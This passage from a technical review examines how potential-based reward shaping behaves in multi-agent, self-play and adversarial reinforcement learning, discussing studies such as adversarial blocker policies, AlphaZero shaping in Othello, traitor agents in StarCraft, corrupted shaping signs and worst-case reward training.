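The equilibria of this task are unknown, so the shaped takers may have performed better at the end because they reached a better equilibrium, as in the small game, or because the unshaped takers needed more time. The role-based potential also depends on the takers' actions. Devlin and Kudenko had proved the equilibrium theorem only for potentials that depend on the state alone, though they expected it to extend to potentials that also depend on actions.

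### You Shall Not Pass

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a finish line. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained both players at once with PPO, each against randomly chosen older versions of the other. The runner gets 1,000 for crossing the line and −1,000 for failing. The blocker gets −1,000 if the runner crosses. If the runner fails, the blocker gets 1,000 if it is still standing at the end and 0 otherwise.

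Humanoids that begin with random movements can't walk, so they almost never win by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore added rewards at every step early in training. The runner gained points for moving forward and staying upright, and lost points for effort, hard impacts and its distance from the goal. The blocker gained points for staying upright and for the runner's distance from the goal, and lost points for effort and hard impacts.

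These rewards are not potential-based, because nothing subtracts them later. The agent earned 5 points per step just for staying upright. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, an agent that stood still forever would collect a discounted total of 5/0.005 = 1,000 points from this reward, as much as for an immediate win.

The protection came from fading. At each step the players received

α × (step reward) + (1 − α) × (result, if the game has just ended)

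and α fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 500 training iterations. The step rewards therefore lasted for only about 10–15% of training, and for the rest of it the players learned from the result alone. Behboudian and colleagues' method of fading out advice rests on the same idea, but with two learners, the early rewards may still affect which equilibrium they reach.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of fading out the step rewards by training other agents that kept them throughout. They compared the two kinds of agent in two other games, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out called Kick and Defend, with 800 games per comparison. The agents whose step rewards had faded won clearly. When the step rewards stayed, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards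 the goal instead of shooting. Such failures would be expected if the step rewards changed the optimal policy, but slow learning could also have contributed, which can't be ruled out because the optimal policy isn't known. Bansal and colleagues did not make this comparison in You Shall Not Pass.

### A blocker that lies down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found a serious weakness in the runner from that game. They froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for the result. The new blocker never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the original blocker, and needed less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

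The new blocker won by adopting postures that the runner's neural network handled badly, not by physically obstructing the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. The same runner, still unable to see its opponent, lost 78% of games to the original blocker, so seeing the opponent helps in an ordinary game. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the new blocker's success, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The runner received accurate readings, unlike in an attack on perception, but the effect was similar.

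If only winning counts, the original runner and blocker were not in equilibrium, because the blocker could do far better by changing its policy. Under the rewards used in the original training, however, the new blocker's policy is worse than the original's if the original blocker was on its feet whenever it won. A blocker that wins while lying down gets 0, so the new blocker would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −140, while the original would have averaged 470 − 530 = −60.

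The requirement to stand acts as an extra reward beyond those for winning and losing, and it isn't potential-based. It discouraged the blocker from using a tactic that worked, so the runner may have had little practice against that tactic. This can't be the whole explanation. In Kick and Defend, a goalkeeper that made a save got 1,000 even if it had fallen over, and only 500 more for standing. Gleave and colleagues still trained a goalkeeper that beat the kicker without ever standing up.

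Training the runner further against the new blocker protected it from that blocker but not from the next one trained the same way, which did physically interfere. A high win rate against familiar opponents is therefore weak evidence that a policy is worst-case optimal, whether or not shaping was used to train it.

### Shaping in self-play

Long games seem well suited to shaping, because the result comes only at the end. Boeckx and Neyt (2026) tried it on the board game Othello in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, and a neural network estimates the value v of the position at the end of each one. The potential combines seven rules of thumb, such as holding corners and having many legal moves.

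The first method changes the estimates used in this search during training:

v' = v + 0.15 × [ γΦ(end position) − Φ(position before it) ]

The second gives the network an extra task, predicting the potential, in the hope that it will learn useful features of the board. This adds no reward. The experimenters counted the training rounds each version needed to win 75% of games against level 30 of Edax, a strong Othello program, with all shaping switched off during these games.

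Changing the search alone made learning slightly slower than in the ordinary program. The extra prediction task helped a little, but not always. Only the two together were consistently better, and their advantage shrank as the program searched more continuations per move.

The bracket in the formula looks like potential-based shaping, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover this use. With γ = 1, which is usual for AlphaZero, exact shaping would add Φ(end) − Φ(start) along a continuation and lower the value of the end position from v to v − Φ(end), for a total of v − Φ(start). Every continuation from the current position would shift by the same amount, so exact shaping would have no effect on the search. The formula influences the search only because it keeps the last step's difference and omits the rest. The network still learns its values from real results, which limits the damage a poor potential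 can do, but it also learns to imitate the moves that the altered search prefers.

An online war game gives clearer evidence on how long the benefit lasts. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier agent, the best at the time, that was trained with potential-based shaping. Without shaping, self-play had produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped agent won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one. The paper's new agent trained only on wins and losses and still reached superhuman strength, even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

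The paper also compares the two rewards directly, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63%, and the best unshaped agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much data as these runs, and the paper suggests that the gap would keep narrowing. If shaping affected only the speed of learning, the gap would be expected to shrink. The earlier agent's 71.9% could also reflect a head start, a different equilibrium, or both.

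### Traitors and bystanders

Attackers can use shaping too. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studies this in the video game StarCraft II, where a trained team of six or eight soldiers fights an equal number of enemies controlled by the game. The team of six had been winning nearly every battle. Chen and colleagues froze its policy and added one to three traitors, who count as members of the team. Traitors can't shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and break up their formation.

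The traitors' task reward is minus the team's reward. It is hard to learn from because a traitor's movements affect the fighting only indirectly, and traitors trained on it alone tended to run away. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the traitors a potential based on novelty, measured by random network distillation. The potential is high when the *victims* are in positions they don't normally occupy. Before training the traitors, Chen and colleagues trained the novelty measure on battles in which the traitors moved at random, so that ordinary jostling would earn little reward.

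In a six-a-side battle with one traitor, a traitor trained with this method reduced the team's win rate more than one that stood still, moved at random or trained on the task reward alone. The result held for three learning algorithms, with five runs each. The advantage over training on the task reward alone was clearer with two or three traitors. Traitors trained with this method collided with their teammates at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the team's field of view.

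Chen and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the traitors' optimal policy unchanged, and they correctly set the final potential to zero. But the published algorithm updates the novelty measure between arrival in a state and departure. Unless the program stores the value computed on arrival, the value computed on departure will usually be slightly lower, because the measure has just been trained on a similar position. The difference stays in the traitors' reward as a small novelty bonus.

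The study also used maps of the units' movements to compare the potential with a plain novelty bonus. Traitors trained with the plain bonus stayed near the centre of the battle and displaced their teammates less, while those trained with the potential disrupted the team and then withdrew. This fits the idea that a plain bonus rewards novelty for its own sake, but the maps don't show which policy is closer to optimal.

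The attackers in Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, are neutral agents, either units on a StarCraft battlefield or other cars on a simulated road. They influence the victims only by sharing the space with them. The victims' rewards are hidden, so Peng and colleagues built a reward from the ways the victims can fail, such as taking damage or being delayed.

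The attackers can't see the whole battlefield, so a neural network with a memory estimates their reward at each step from what they do see. The program trains this network so that its estimates add up to the final reward, which is large if the victims failed and 0 if they succeeded. If the estimates add up exactly and there is no discounting, every path has the same return as before, so the optimal policies stay the same even though this isn't potential-based shaping. With discounting, the network can change a path's return by assigning the reward to earlier or later steps. Estimation errors can change the return with or without discounting.

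The attacks cut frozen victims' win rate from 95% to 8% in battles of eight against eight. They also cut the success rate from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues also trained attackers on a more traditional reward, the negative of the victims' own reward. In the eight-a-side battles, those attackers lowered the win rate by only about 20 percentage points, compared with about 80 for attackers trained on the estimated reward, and they needed 18 million training episodes instead of 2 million. In the hardest battles, both rewards led to a drop of about 90 points.

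Retraining the victims against fixed attackers raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered their win rate without attackers from 95% to 35%. The best policy against attackers may be a poor one without them. But Peng and colleagues report that the retraining never settled, so the victims may also have forgotten skills that were useful with or without attackers.

### A changed optimum or unfinished learning

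Most of these experiments have the same ambiguity because they measure rewards, wins or collisions after limited training. A low score can mean that shaping made a worse policy optimal, or that the optimal policy stayed the same and the agent hadn't learned it yet. The grid agent with the safety potential may have failed because the potentials left over at the end of an episode changed the task, or because 2,000 episodes were too few against an adversary that was still learning. A high score is also ambiguous, because a reward can distort the task and still help an agent that would otherwise have learned nothing.

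An experiment would directly test danger-based shaping under interference if it combined a potential learned from danger, an opponent that adapts while the agent learns, and a known optimum or equilibrium for comparison.

| Study | Learned danger potential | Other side adapts | Optimum or equilibria known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwou Mindom and colleagues | yes, in one version | yes, in one version | no |
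| Devlin and Kudenko | no | yes, but as a partner | yes |
| Devlin and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Bansal and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Boeckx and Neyt | no | yes | no |
| *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* | no | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | no, novelty | no | no |
| Peng and colleagues | no | no | no |

No published study appears to have all three. The grid study lacks only the third. Each player has 36 cells, which gives only 1,296 combinations of positions, so the experimenters could have frozen the trained adversary, computed the best possible reply to it, and measured how far each agent fell short of that reply, with and without shaping.

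## Experiments with misleading potentials and adversarial rewards

The reward can be wrong because a designer chose a poor potential or because someone chose the reward to do harm. Some experiments compare rewards that in theory have the same optimal policies, so differences in the results show how much a potential affects an agent with limited training.

### Shaping rewards with the wrong sign

In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick corrupted the shaping rewards of agents learning to reach a goal. Their first environment was Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes. The potential rises from 1 at the start to 28 at the goal along a route down the left edge and across the bottom, and is 0.2 everywhere else. Agents without shaping take a diagonal route, so the experimenters could see whether an agent was following the shaping. An agent that leaves the edge route at the cell with potential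 10 immediately loses almost 10 points, and it recovers them only by rejoining the route or reaching the goal.

The program reversed the sign of each shaping reward with probability e, which ranged from 0 to 0.5. After a reversal, a step towards the goal earned a penalty and a step back earned a reward. Edmondson and Petrick trained four algorithms, with 15 runs at each value of e. Q-learning and DQN learned Frozen Lake. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that favours varied actions, learned to push a ball through a simulated maze called Point Maze.

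| Algorithm | Reuses stored steps | Learning became unstable | Learning became unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | above 0.35 | just below 0.4 |
| PPO | no | above 0.3 | just below 0.4 |
| SAC | yes | above 0.2 | just below 0.3 |
| DQN | yes | above 0.1 | just below 0.3 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Of the 60 DQN agents trained at error rates from 0 to 0.3, 59 found a good policy within 10,000 episodes. An error rate of 0.1 roughly doubled the time Q-learning needed. PPO learned about as fast at an error rate of 0.3 as with no errors, but failed completely at 0.5.

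Random reversals don't change the optimal policies. A shaping reward F that keeps its sign with probability 1 − e has an average of

(1 − e)F − eF = (1 − 2e)F

This is potential-based shaping with (1 − 2e)Φ in place of Φ, so policy invariance holds for expected returns. (The goal's potential should be zero, not 28, but for e below 0.5 this only makes reaching the goal quickly more attractive.) The errors mainly add noise. At e = 0.1, the shaping reward averages 0.8F, with a standard deviation of 0.6|F|. At e = 0.4, it averages only 0.2F, with a standard deviation of 0.98|F|, nearly five times the average. An agent can average out this noise, but only with much more experience.

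An adversary who chose which signs to reverse could change the optimal policy. On the unguarded map with the bad potential, the step from L1 to L2 earns a shaping reward of −0.10. If the adversary always reverses the sign of this reward alone, the detour's return rises from 0.31 to 0.49, above the bridge's 0.40.

DQN and SAC store each step with its corrupted reward and train on it many times. Edmondson and Petrick suspect this is why errors hurt these two algorithms more. They suggest recomputing the shaping reward whenever the agent reuses a step, which would draw a new sign each time, so the errors would tend to average out. They didn't test the idea, and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

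Shaping also affected which route the agents learned when there were no errors. In Frozen Lake, Q-learning agents with the uncorrupted potential took the edge route and never tried the diagonal during evaluation. Edmondson and Petrick call the edge route inefficient, but it may be no longer than the diagonal, because an agent that can move only up, down, left or right has to cross the grid in a staircase. If the edge route is inefficient, these agents stopped at a suboptimal policy, like the greedy learner that settled on the detour.

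In Point Maze, the ball can move diagonally, so the diagonal is shorter than the edge route. SAC agents still settled on the edge route. PPO agents used the edge route in training, but took the diagonal in tests when they always took their average action instead of sampling one. Edmondson and Petrick don't explain this. The 1999 theorem doesn't strictly apply to this environment, because the shaping formula omits γ and depends on whether the ball is moving. As printed, the formula would reward the ball for leaving the edge route, so the program presumably used a different one.

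### Shaping a safety cost

Potential-based shaping can also disrupt learning when nobody corrupts it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) studies a shield that hands control to a backup policy whenever the agent proposes too risky an action. The backup policy learns to avoid breaking a safety rule. Such a rule can depend on the order of events, so an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, tracks the agent's progress towards a violation. In the shaping test, a grid of 225 cells and an automaton with 22 states gave 4,950 combinations to learn about.

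To speed this up, Goodall and Belardinelli added potential-based shaping to the safety cost, which without shaping is 1 for a violation and 0 for any other step. They compared two potentials. The automated potential comes from value iteration on the automaton and is higher in states closer to a violation, so moving towards a violation increases the cost. The cycle-based potential is the number of steps the automaton needs to return to its starting state.

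The automated potential made learning less stable and led to a worse policy, while the cycle-based potential made learning more stable and gave the best result. The difference was greater for a Q-learner that had no shield and instead subtracted 10 times the safety cost from its reward. In the main experiments, without shaping, this learner earned about 22 points per episode and obeyed the rule in about 95% of episodes. With the automated potential, it collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned nothing. The cycle-based potential improved both its safety and its reward.

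The 1999 theorem doesn't cover the backup policy's training, because Goodall and Belardinelli start discounting costs only after a violation, while their shaping formula includes γ throughout. Entering a state with potential v adds γv to the cost and leaving it subtracts v, so each step at that potential lowers the total cost by (1 − γ)v. The automated potential therefore slightly lowers the cost of lingering near a violation. With γ = 0.99 and v = 1, lingering for 100 steps lowers the total cost by 1. A violation adds a total cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the agent would accept an extra 1% risk of one in exchange. The cycle-based potential worked better but is even further from the theorem's conditions, since it is infinite at a violation.

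For the Q-learner without a shield, the shaping would amount to a potential of −10v under ordinary discounting, so the optimum, the best trade-off between reward and safety, would stay the same. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to how easily small changes in the cost upset this trade-off. They report the shaping results only as learning curves, so readers can't tell whether the optimum changed or the agent failed to reach it.

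*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) used the same automated method on the task reward in a hard task with keys and doors. All ten agents with shaping found an optimal policy, compared with one of ten without it. The thesis is mainly about attacks on reward machines, which are automata that compute the agent's reward from events such as "button pressed". An attacker who hides or invents events can make a trained agent lose track of its task. In one test world, random false events on half of all steps made agents fail in 55% of episodes.

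### An adversary who chooses the reward

Liu and colleagues train an agent against the worst permitted reward. They limit the adversary to one reward from each family of rewards that differ only by a potential term. This loses no generality, because all the rewards in a family rank policies the same way.

In their two-state task, this narrows the search from two numbers to one. The rewards for the two actions, r₁ and r₂, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the permitted rewards form a square. A potential adds the same number to both rewards, so the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.5) belong to one family, in which the first action is better by 0.2. Each family is a diagonal line across the square, and families differ only in the value of r₁ − r₂.

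A single pair, such as (0.2, 0) or (0.1, −0.1), can represent the whole family, so the adversary only has to search a line instead of a square.

Searching only along the line can save an adversary many tests when it has to test rewards one by one. Suppose the permitted rewards form a thin strip in which the difference lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and the adversary wants to find the worst reward to within 0.001. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would need about 16,000 tests to search the strip, but only 20 to search the line.

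More often, an adversary follows a gradient. It estimates how a small change to each reward would affect the agent's return, then changes the rewards in the direction that lowers the return fastest. The method requires a starting potential of zero, so potential terms don't affect the return and the exact gradient never points towards them, although an estimated gradient can.

Suppose the adversary considers raising the potential of B by 0.1 on the unguarded map. The reward for stepping from S to B would rise by 0.09, and the reward for stepping from B to G would fall by 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting. Over a complete trip, the two changes cancel. But if the adversary's sample contains more first steps than second steps, the change appears to help the agent, and if it contains more second steps, the change appears to harm it. The adversary then raises and lowers the potential in response to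 sampling errors, which brings it no closer to a reward that would actually hurt the agent. Sampling only complete trips would avoid this error.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small grid where each step costs 0.01 and the goal gives a reward of 1. After each of 300 policy updates, the adversary took 20 gradient steps within a fixed limit on how far it could move the rewards. Throughout training, a substantial part of the ordinary adversary's changes went into potential terms. When the adversary was restricted to one representative per family, that part was close to zero and the agent reached a clearly higher worst-case return. In theory, every policy has the same worst-case return against both adversaries, so the better result must come from more effective training.

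### Gains without a searching adversary

In larger tasks, searching for the worst reward before every policy update takes too long. Liu and colleagues avoid the search by using a known equivalence. For certain sets of permitted rewards, training against the worst one is the same as training on the original reward with either a bonus for acting unpredictably (the entropy objective) or a penalty for departing from a reference policy (the KL objective).

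The method fits a neural network Φ to the agent's latest experience and subtracts γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the reward. It chooses Φ to make the remaining reward as small as possible, by the same measure that defines the permitted set. PPO then trains the agent on this remaining reward.

They compared this with ordinary PPO training on the same two objectives in eight environments: five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robot hand that manipulates a pen. Each result is an average over five training runs, scored by the original reward. The return improved in every environment under both objectives, and the mean return rose by 17.6% for the entropy objective and 39.0% for the KL objective. Environments with large scores dominate these figures. HalfCheetah, whose return rose from 1,583 to 3,288, and the robot hand account for about two thirds of the KL gain. With every environment weighted equally,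 the average gains are about 18% and 34%.

The method is in effect potential-based shaping with a learned potential, −Φ, and its main benefit may be easier learning. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, agents trained with the method nearly solved the task almost at once, while the others needed about 200,000 steps to catch up. A more efficient adversary can't explain the gains in these experiments, because no adversary searched for rewards. A better optimum shouldn't explain them either, because the reward changed only by a potential term.

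### Equal optima, unequal results

In a further test, to isolate the effect of the learned potential term, Liu and colleagues trained the two-legged robot Walker2d on a misleading reward. They added about 3 points whenever the original reward was zero or negative, so the robot could be rewarded for walking backwards. They then varied how much of the potential term the reward included, keeping the amount of training the same. Measured by the original reward, the average return fell from −188 without the term to −197 with a quarter of it, −207 with half, −252 with three quarters and −260 with all of it.

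All five rewards should have the same optimal policies, yet the returns differ by up to 72 points. A potential term that doesn't change the optimal policies can still make a large difference to an agent with limited training. However, all five agents did very badly compared with agents trained without the misleading bonus, which scored 2,862 with ordinary training and 3,386 with the new method. The comparison may also be flawed, because the theory assumes that tasks never end, but a Walker2d episode stops when the robot falls. The paper doesn't mention setting the final potential to zero, and if the program left it at another value, the term also changed how much return an agent lost by falling.

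The choice of potential matters as well. With the same misleading bonus and the entropy objective, four robots had these average returns:

| Potential term removed from the reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,187 | −260 | −314 | 379 |
| Learned, using the measure that defines the permitted set | 2,288 | −188 | −138 | 446 |
| Learned, using least squares | 1,492 | −199 | −145 | 474 |
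| From a random, untrained network | 1,252 | −226 | −362 | 338 |

Both learned potentials helped all four robots. The random potential raised average returns for two robots and lowered them for the other two.

Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss used to fit Φ is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so the proof doesn't cover the agents in the larger experiments. Fitting Φ also requires sampling possible actions in each state, and with too few samples, such as four in Hopper, the method can do worse than ordinary training. The fitting adds roughly 10–25% to the training time. The method also removes only potential terms, although other changes can leave the optimal policies the same, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
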